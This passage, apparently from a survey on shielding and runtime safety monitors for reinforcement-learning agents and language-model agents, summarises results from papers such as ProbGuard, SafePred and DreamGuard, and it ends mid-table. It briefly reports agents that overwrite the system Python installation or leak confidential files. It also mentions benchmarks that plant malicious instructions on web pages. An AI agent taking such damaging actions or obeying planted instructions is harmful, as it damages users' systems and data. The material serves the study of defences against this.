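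In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crossed a slippery grid with lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward didn't show that it was safe.

### Allowing a small risk

The shields that protected this agent from the lava blocked an action only if its risk exceeded a threshold, 1% in one test and 0.1% in another, so accidents were still possible. Such shields are useful where requiring absolute safety would block almost every action. Könighofer and colleagues flew a drone past buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of blowing it off course. A shield that permitted no risk sent it on a long detour. When the shield allowed a risk of up to 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps, the drone took a shorter route. It also learned faster and collected more reward than it did with the strict shield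 or with none.

However, a threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses four times between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent chooses B all four times, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

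Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this problem has no complete solution. If no risk is acceptable, the shield described above is both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a safe policy. But for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that is both safe and fully permissive.

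The proof needs only five states. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The risk limit is 50%, so a policy that takes the fatal action on only one side is acceptable. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow the fatal action on either side. But then it also allows a policy that takes the fatal action on both sides, which is certain to kill the agent. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because each run reveals the agent's action on only one side.

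Heck and colleagues settle for shields that are always safe and gradually become more permissive. These shields start with the safest actions and add choices the agent has tried, as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by making the agent state, at each step, how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states, before it learns which will occur. In the coin example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages to the permitted 50%. The shield would then allow the fatal action on the left but not on the right. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The method also works with probabilities estimated from data, using ranges that contain the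 true values with high confidence. In the paper's experiments, shields that relied on single best estimates could violate the limit.

*RECREG* (2026) has a mode that needs no explicit model. It directly learns an estimate of how safe actions are, and the method has convergence guarantees.

### Safe but never finished

A shield that enforces only safety doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. The agent on the server could obey the backup rule forever by doing nothing. An agent may also take an allowed action that makes its goal impossible to reach. For example, a drone could avoid every collision but run down its battery, land in a field, and never deliver its package.

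A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. It has no bad prefixes, so the shields described so far have nothing to block.

One remedy is to add a deadline. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a drone that is late has already broken it. Bloem and colleagues used deadlines this way in 2015, but longer deadlines sometimes made the shield much slower to compute. For one common type of rule, the computation time rose from 5.4 seconds with a deadline of 12 steps to 377 seconds with 16. For a simpler rule, which required only that some event happen, a deadline of 256 steps took 33 seconds.

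Another remedy is to shrink the winning region to the states from which the agent can stay safe and achieve its goal. The shield then blocks moves that would strand the drone as well as moves that would crash it. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build such shields in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the goal remains achievable from every state the agent visits, but their shield doesn't make the agent pursue it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this can be enough if the agent occasionally takes a random action, since it will eventually reach the goal by chance.

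*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and pushes the agent towards the goal. Its post-shield works on a trained agent that chooses actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero. It also counts how many chances to make progress the agent has passed up since it last took one. If the agent would take a progress-making action with probability μ and has passed up n chances, the shield replaces μ with μ + γn, where γ sets the strength of the push, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, an action that the agent would choose 1% of the time reaches about 50% after ten missed chances. Once the agent takes the action, the count returns to zero.

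In a simulated moon landing, Anand and colleagues started with an agent that had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield could prevent crashes but could not bring the lander to the pad, so they used their method to enforce a landing there. They also tested the method on 383 random grids, where a robot collected rewards in one region and had to keep returning to another. For a similar average reward, the robot returned far more often with their method than when they simply made its choices more random. A higher γ increased visits and lowered the reward, especially where the two regions were far apart.

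This kind of shield interferes even when no violation is near, so it lacks minimal interference in the sense used for safety. Anand and colleagues instead prove that a small enough γ makes the loss of reward as small as desired, provided that the whole state space lies in the winning region and other conditions hold.

Liveness also requires stronger assumptions about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. If high water must also always go down eventually, no controller can guarantee this, because the methane might never clear. The designer has to add the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, again and again. Trying to compute the region reveals that this assumption is missing.

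Assumptions can also prove false while the agent is running. The pump's original rules assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When both occurred in a test, the rule for high water contradicted the rule for methane, and an ordinary shield that had worked perfectly in training failed every time. Georgescu and colleagues' system detected the broken assumption, changed the rule to "pump when the water is high and there is no methane", and computed a new shield. The system then met the revised rules in every test. A fixed controller built from the revised rules also met them every time, but earned a lower reward, about −1,018 compared with −765.

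In a similar test in Seaquest, the shield's model assumed that oxygen fell at a constant rate, but it actually fell twice as fast below a certain level. Shields computed from the old rate no longer protected the submarine. The repaired shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and blocked only the dives it could no longer complete safely.

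## The model of the environment that the test needs

The submarine's first shield failed because its model contained the wrong rate of oxygen loss, although its rule and algorithm were correct. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that a designer needs "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe" to block unsafe actions. They argue that the need for a model is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

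### Why no test can do without one

In the server example, the agent's log looks the same whether deleting the backup is harmless or fatal, so a test without a model of the environment has to allow the deletion in both cases or block it in both.

Without a model, an agent could tell safe actions from unsafe ones only by trying them. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) make this point about unshielded agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe unless there is a gas leak. They also tested unshielded agents that received a list of the states the environment might be in. This helped the agents learn, but they still made unsafe choices because the list contained nothing about what could happen next.

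Experience can also mislead an agent. If the conversion succeeds 999 times in a thousand, an agent that deletes the backup will almost always see no harm, and will learn that deleting backups is a safe way to free disk space.

### How little the model may contain

The model of the water tank contains only limits on inflow and outflow, with no probabilities. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent should learn to reduce. For the car that drove around a block, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

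Such a simplified model is called an *abstraction* and can have far fewer states than the full environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shielded agent that played Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots are left. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and without them about 10¹² states remain.

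The abstraction must be *conservative*, which means that it allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and possibly more. If P gives the real transition probabilities and P′ those of the model, the condition is

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield computed from such a model also works in the real environment, as long as the rule is only to avoid bad states. A strategy that wins against every response in the model also wins against the real responses, which are a subset of them. (The sentence that introduces the theorem in their paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is clear.)

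If the agent must also reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the real environment. An extra transition can make a safe state look dangerous, which is only inconvenient, but it can also make an unreachable goal look reachable. For example, if a door sometimes opens in the model but never opens in the real environment, the agent may wait in front of it forever.

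Designers can make a model conservative by using pessimistic estimates. For their driving tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking power. For simulated grids, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model with a single command, and the user never has to read it. This is possible because a programmer has already written down the rules of the simulation, which nobody has done for most real environments.

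### When the model leaves out a real behaviour

Suppose the real tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second, but the model limits it to 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and a second later the tank holds 96, which is impossible in the model. The agent can no longer be sure of keeping the rules. If it leaves the valve open for the required three seconds, the level may reach 102 litres, and if it closes the valve early, it breaks the three-second rule. With the correct inflow limit, the shield would have stopped the agent from opening the valve above 90 litres.

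In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, a state counts as safe if the rule is unbroken or the environment has already departed from the model. They represent all such departures by a single state, which they call the "paradise state". Once the game reaches it, the agent has won whatever happens next.

Departures from the model count as wins for the agent. If they counted as losses, the environment could win from any state by departing, so the winning region would be empty and the method useless. The guarantee therefore covers only environments that fit the model, and the correctness proof shows that the agent can break the rule only after the environment has departed from it.

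However, every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so the shield allows everything from then on. In the tank, it would stop intervening after the first rise of 3 litres, when the danger was greatest. A designer can at least use the departure as an alarm, as Georgescu and colleagues did when they repaired the rules for the mine pump. But if the agent opened the valve at 93 litres, the alarm would sound at 96, which is too late.

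Even small errors in the model can take the agent out of the winning region. In the pedestrian tests of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the simulated car occasionally reached states with no allowed action, because the model represented positions and speeds only in coarse steps. The car never violated the rule in these tests, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### When the model allows too much

Adding enough behaviours to the model ensures that it includes every real one, but each addition can shrink the winning region. Allowing an inflow of 3 litres per second lowers the highest level at which the agent may open the valve from 93 to 90 litres. Allowing 33 litres per second leaves no winning region. Even a tank holding 1 litre could then overflow within three seconds of the valve opening, so the agent could never safely refill it.

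An empty winning region is easy to notice because the shield cannot start. One that is too small is harder to notice because the agent stays safe but accomplishes less, and nothing in its record shows that the blocked actions were harmless.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far, we have assumed that the shield observes the current state exactly. If it can't, it must track the set B of all states the environment might be in. After action a and observation z, the new set contains every state that a could have led to from a state in B and that could have produced z. Carr and colleagues' shield allows an action only if every set that could result is winning, meaning that a single strategy is safe from all the states in the set.

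This is stricter than requiring each state to be winning. Suppose an agent must turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks the same. Each corridor is winning for an agent that can tell which one it is in, but the set containing both is not winning, because either turn may be fatal. Similarly, if the server agent cannot read the calendar, its shield has to block the deletion even on nights without a conversion.

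The absolute guarantee still holds, and the shield still needs no probabilities. But n states can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, so even the eight-state server has 255. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this growth by building the shield from connected parts, each of which tracks sets up to a fixed size.

The method works poorly if the agent perceives its surroundings through a neural network that occasionally confuses almost any state with any other. Observations then rarely rule out any states, so the set of possible states stays large and the shield blocks too much. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports that Carr and colleagues' shield could be too conservative to use in such cases. Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often the network makes each mistake.

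They start with an ordinary shield, computed as if the state were visible. Labelled examples then provide a range for the probability of each observation in each state. As the agent acts, the method tracks every probability distribution over the states, or *belief*, that fits these ranges and the observations so far. It allows an action a only if

min over all such beliefs b of Σ b(s) ≥ β,

where the sum runs over the states s in which the ordinary shield would allow a. Suppose β is 0.9 and the beliefs put the probability that no conversion is pending anywhere between 0.85 and 0.97. The shield blocks the deletion, because the lowest value is below 0.9.

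The guarantee is now that, with high probability over the labelled data, every allowed action meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four tasks, including an aircraft taxiing by camera, and it improved safety over earlier methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples beliefs has no such guarantee. The ranges also depend on the examples, so if none of them include fog, a camera's error rates in fog may fall outside the ranges.

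Observations can also arrive late. With a delay of d steps, the shield has only the state from d steps ago and the actions sent since, so it must allow for every state the environment could now be in. The time needed to solve the game directly can grow exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve it for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so they can discard it before the next round.

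Their guarantee remains absolute as long as the real delay never exceeds the assumed maximum. They measured how delay affected performance in a grid where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. Without a delay, the robot collected 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps on average, and the shield intervened 90.9 times. With a three-step delay, it collected 26.8 treasures and the shield intervened 122 times, because it had to keep the robot farther from the child's last known position.

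### Probabilistic shields

When no action is perfectly safe, a shield can compare risks. For each action a, Jansen and colleagues compute v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If v* is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield allows a when

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

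Because the rule is relative, the shield always leaves the agent an action, even in states where an ordinary shield would block every action. But the permitted risk therefore varies widely. If the safest action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk. If the safest action carries a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with an 80% risk.

The remaining guarantee is weak because v(a) is calculated as if the agent will make the safest choice at every later step. The shield does not enforce this, so a series of poor choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. Jansen and colleagues considered assuming the worst later choices instead, but such a shield could be too restrictive or leave the agent with no action.

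In Pac-Man, they learned the ghosts' behaviour by counting their moves in small mazes, then computed risks over the next ten steps. They chose a short horizon because errors in a learned model add up over time and the probability of an eventual violation is often 1. The results cover 300 training games for each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
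|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, the player survived longer and scored more, but the ghosts eventually surrounded it. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent this. A shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can lead the agent into a position that is already lost. The exact winning region has no such limit, because the algorithm that computes it runs until its result stops changing.

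Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* how abrupt this effect can be. In one test, an agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to disaster. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield made no difference, and the trained agent came to harm in 40.1% of runs. With a horizon of 100 steps, it never came to harm, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A designer who had tested horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that looking further ahead was pointless.

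Small risks also accumulate over long runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent has perfect perception and never gets stuck, it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the shield's risk threshold. With a 1% threshold, this bound falls to about 37% after 100 steps.

### Models learned during training

If nobody can supply a model, the agent may be able to learn one while it trains. The designer then has to decide whether the shield should allow actions whose effects are still unknown. The agent may have to fail before the shield can protect it if these actions are allowed, but it may never find out which are safe if they are blocked.

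*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) allows them. Its program records all sequences of actions and results in a tree, then merges points in the tree that seem to behave alike. If an action did harm at one point, the shield can also block it at similar points where the agent has never tried it. To avoid merging points on too little evidence, the program requires them to share a sufficiently long continuation. It regularly rebuilds the model and the shield during training.

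Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model is a valid abstraction of the real system. Until then, the shield reduces failures during training but is not guaranteed to prevent them. In a car-racing game, the car spun out of control in about 77% fewer training episodes with the shield. In a small grid with a second robot, episodes with collisions fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers in the grid were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for controllers trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the merging had also blocked useful exploration.

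Later work has focused on environments where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Brorholt and colleagues (2026) count transitions during training and compute a range for each probability. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower end and allows it.

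A robust shield treats an action that the agent has hardly tried the same as one known to be risky. It can permanently block large parts of the environment, because the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. This gives up some safety during training to make the shield less restrictive later.

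In one test, an agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. After training without a shield, the agent had an unsafe run 99.2% of the time. With the learned shield this fell to about 4%, roughly the same as with a shield computed from the true probabilities (4.5%). The average reward was 8.3 with the learned shield and 19.9 with the exact one, so in this test not knowing the true probabilities lowered the agent's reward without making it less safe. In an aircraft test, robust shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because the better ones were still unexplored. The estimator used in these tests gives no statistical guarantee from finite data.

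Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get such a guarantee by collecting data before training starts. They sample each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator and compute ranges that contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The shielded agent then keeps its total risk below the limit with the same confidence, both during and after training. With too few samples, the ranges are so wide that no shield can meet the limit, which happened in a slippery version of Pac-Man.

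Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If the conversion on the server fails once in a thousand runs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trial runs will contain no failure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has a known minimum probability. With such a minimum, enough samples can show with high confidence that no transition is missing. So a shield built from data still needs some prior knowledge of the environment, and someone has to run the dangerous actions, if only in a simulator.

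*ProSh* (2025) replaces an explicit model with a learned estimate called a backup critic, so its safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy instead of the model's. This is a problem early in training, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Splitting a large problem into parts

Some environments are well understood but too large for a single shield. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues gave each car in a line its own shield, based on a model that left out most of the other cars. This made each model more conservative, because it allowed for anything the omitted cars might do. Assuming that the car behind will not cause a crash rules out some of these possibilities.

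In general, the method puts the shields in order, and each may rely only on guarantees from earlier shields. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every shield exists under these assumptions and the shields are compatible, together they enforce the rule for the whole line.

The absolute guarantee still holds as long as every car uses its shield. If one driver switches theirs off, the shield of the car ahead relies on a false assumption. Separate shields may also restrict the cars more than a joint shield would, since a joint shield could allow moves that are safe only if several cars coordinate.

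Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the line of ten cars with a maximum gap of 200 metres, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used a copy for each of the nine controlled cars. They observed no violations in their tests.

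Jansen and colleagues also split their problem by computing the risk from each ghost separately and combining the results as if the risks were independent. This made large mazes manageable, but it may underestimate the danger when ghosts close in from several sides. Each calculation assumes the player takes the best escape route from one ghost, and that route may lead to another.

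## Cheaper tests when the region cannot be computed

An agent that works through a computer screen or a web browser is harder to shield than a line of ten cars, because there are far too many states to list and nobody has written down how every website, program and other user may respond. A designer who cannot compute the winning region can still test each action in ways that take less computation, though each produces different errors. The designer can look a few steps ahead, require a known way back to safety, or use a learned model to predict whether the agent will break a rule.

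### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Video games suit the first test because a program can try out moves in a copy of the game. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and checked seven trained agents against them. All seven agents broke 24 of the rules, and only four rules held for every agent.

Before each action, their shield runs the game forward H steps and forbids the action if no choice of later moves keeps the game safe for that long. The games are deterministic once they have started, so the agent can follow any safe path the shield finds. With n actions, there may be nᴴ paths to check. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so looking five steps ahead can mean checking about 1.9 million paths. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it first tries the moves the agent would make anyway and searches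 for others only if those are unsafe.

For the two agents that Giacobbe and Kroening shielded, searching five steps ahead was enough to enforce every rule whose violations always come from recent moves. In *Assault*, for example, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life, but can prevent this by holding fire at the last moment. In *Bowling*, one rule forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier, so a five-step search finds nothing wrong with it. If the shield later finds no safe path, it allows the agent's chosen action.

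*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) states that such a shield can fail whenever the violation comes more steps after the fatal action than the shield looks ahead. In the water tank, a shield that looked two seconds ahead would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, because the level can reach at most 98 litres in that time and the overflow comes only in the third second.

A fixed horizon amounts to stopping the backward calculation of the winning region after a fixed number of passes. The resulting set contains the whole winning region, plus some lost states that further passes would have removed. With an exact simulator, the test therefore never blocks an action that the full calculation would allow, but it does allow some actions that doom the agent.

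*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the exact simulator with a learned model of the environment. The method simulates the agent's current policy many times and estimates the probability that the agent stays safe for the next n steps. If the estimate is too low, a backup policy takes over.

With an exact model, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) simulations are enough to estimate the true probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is only 185 simulations, regardless of the size of the environment.

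The accuracy of a learned model is a bigger obstacle. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee requires the model's next-state probabilities to be within ε/n of the true ones, measured by total variation distance. For a horizon of n = 100 steps and an error of ε = 0.1, the model may be off by at most 0.001 per step. They therefore simulate only a short stretch and estimate the risk after it with a learned *safety critic*.

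### Requiring a known way back

The second test uses a *backup policy*, a fixed way of returning to safety, such as braking. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced this version of it. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's proposed action to find the next state.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
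3. If the simulation reaches a set of states where the backup policy can keep the system safe forever, and passes through no unsafe state on the way, the shield allows the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the shield carries out the backup policy's action instead.

A state that passes this test is called *recoverable*. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a backup policy that stops a vehicle. The policy works only if the vehicle is still far enough from the obstacle.

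Bastani proves by induction that an agent starting in a recoverable state stays safe. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the proposed action, the test has already shown that the next state is recoverable. If the shield uses the backup policy instead, the system moves one step along a route to safety, so the next state is also recoverable. The agent therefore visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe.

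The guarantee holds indefinitely, although the shield simulates at most N steps. The computation per action grows with N but not with the number of states, because the shield checks only the state it is about to enter. The backup policy can even be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield checks each time whether the policy works from that state.

This test makes the opposite mistake to a fixed horizon. Every recoverable state is in the winning region, because the backup policy is a strategy that keeps the agent safe from there. But some winning states are not recoverable, either because only a different strategy would work or because the backup policy needs more than N steps. If R is the set of recoverable states, W the winning region and W_H the set of states that pass a lookahead of H steps, then with an exact model

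R ⊆ W ⊆ W_H

Suppose the backup policy on the server is to do nothing. The shield then blocks the deletion of the last backup when a conversion is pending and allows it otherwise, as the winning-region test would. If the agent is later allowed to cancel conversions, deleting the backup is safe even with a conversion pending, because the agent can cancel the conversion afterwards. The shield would still block the deletion, because doing nothing would not protect the records.

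Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole upright. Over 200 steps, the length used in training, the shielded and unshielded carts both stayed safe, but the shielded one covered less distance. Over 1,000 steps, the shielded cart still stayed safe, while almost none of the states the unshielded cart visited were safe. Another version of the shield could hold the pole steady but had no policy for bringing a moving cart back to a state where it could do so. With this weaker fallback, the cart was just as safe but hardly moved, which shows that a better fallback lets the agent do more.

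These results assume that the shield can predict exactly what each action does. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to systems with random behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and requires only that the backup policy succeed with high probability, so its guarantee is probabilistic. Running this check at every step took up most of the training time.

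An agent on a real computer would need a simulator that shows what a command does to that machine and whether the fallback still works afterwards. Most recent work on language-model agents instead tries to predict violations with learned models.

### ProbGuard: estimating the risk from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025, revised 2026) describes a household agent that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then goes to fetch a package. A rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out does not break the rule, but the risk grows the longer the agent stays away.

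ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, in this case whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether its time away has reached the limit. Each combination of these facts is an abstract state. ProbGuard then records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. For example, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on next in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of about 17%.

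The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Unlike a Markov decision process, it has no choice of actions, because the probabilities already include the agent's behavior. Wang and Wei add one to the count of every transition that the designer has not ruled out, so that the model doesn't treat a transition as impossible just because it was never observed.

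During a new run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt that names the rule and the predicted risk. For instance, with a threshold of 0.9, an estimate of 0.86 triggers a warning, and the agent may respond by turning off the stove before it leaves.

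Wang and Wei tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks, because the agent could correct its plan and carry on. However, about one run in seven was still unsafe.

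The same method predicted traffic violations in a driving simulator, where the driving software was not a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, which also produced the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

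The estimated probabilities can be wrong because they are based on too little data. Wang and Wei used 30 runs for each task or scenario, but they would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee with 95% confidence that the household estimates are within 0.1 of the true values. The probabilities can also be wrong, however many runs the program records, if the facts chosen for the abstract state leave out something that affects the agent's next move, such as an earlier instruction.

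Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, also use Markov chains, to study leaks such as an agent reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. They found from 357 recorded runs of 40 tasks that the risk depended heavily on the type of task. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mildly risky state had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in technical tasks the chance was below 5% from any state.

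### SafePred: asking a language model about the consequences

A Markov chain needs recorded runs of similar tasks. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model's general knowledge to predict what an action will do. The paper describes an agent observed setting up a Python project. The project did not run with the computer's version of Python, so the agent changed that version for the whole system instead of creating a separate environment. This solved the immediate problem, but other programs and important services depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could require reinstalling the system.

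A check of only the current screen and the proposed action would probably approve this change. SafePred gives a second language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety policies. This model describes in words the action's immediate effects and its effects on the rest of the task. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and the program converts that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

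SafePred does not simulate a long series of future screens. Chen and colleagues consider these simulations unreliable, because websites change and an attacker may add a malicious instruction at any point. In one of their cases, the agent was about to type a password into a command. The model predicted that the password could later leak through logs or saved scripts, and the agent stopped to let a person enter it.

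They tested the system with an agent based on GPT-4o. The OS-Harm benchmark covers desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or follow a malicious instruction on the screen. WASP places malicious instructions on web pages. HarmonyGuard, one of the systems they compared, also checks actions against policies and gives feedback, but it does not predict later consequences.

| Protection | OS-Harm: complied with policies | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: complied with policies | WASP: task completed |
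|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best overall result in every column, but most of these tests involved immediate dangers. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already complied with the policies in 41 of them (93.2%). With SafePred, the agent complied in all 44, so the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed only one. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but their overall and short-term figures imply 11 of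 44, or 25%, compared with ten for the unprotected agent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms. They also note that a predictor can block useful actions if it is too pessimistic, or let harm through if it is too optimistic. Smaller models without extra training often treated reasonable exploration as dangerous. The protection roughly tripled the average running time, from 78.5 to 232.6 seconds.

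### DreamGuard: a small model trained on labelled runs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second language model with a small neural network that updates a compact summary of the run after each step. A language model still turns text into numbers, but it does not write out any reasoning. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and derives two risk scores from it, one for whether the action is dangerous now and one for whether the run is heading towards danger.

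To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps of recorded runs by their distance from the first hazardous action. The step just before that action gets 1, the step before it about 0.51, and the one before that about 0.26. All earlier steps get 0. If the agent lost its last chance to guarantee safety ten steps before the hazard, that step would still be labeled 0, the same as a safe step.

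DreamGuard was trained on runs from *SafetyDrift* and tested on other runs from the same collection. It raised an alarm in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones, while SafePred raised one in 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. DreamGuard took about 0.03 seconds per check, compared with 7.7 seconds for SafePred. The choice of test may explain part of the gap in accuracy, since SafePred was designed for agents that work through a screen and was not trained on these runs.

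DreamGuard performed worse on tasks from other collections. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, it detected 76.9% of unsafe runs but raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. SafePred detected only 33.5%, with false alarms in 5.1%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how early the alarms came. On *SafetyDrift*, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where the dangers are more immediate, it did so in only 34.8%. Even on *SafetyDrift*, some alarms came at the last moment. In one run, where an agent was updating a vulnerable software package, the risk score rose from 0.007 just before the hazardous step to 0.921 at that step, when DreamGuard stopped the agent.

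In a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, an agent based on GPT-5.1 used simulated tools.

| Protection | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% | 94.23% |
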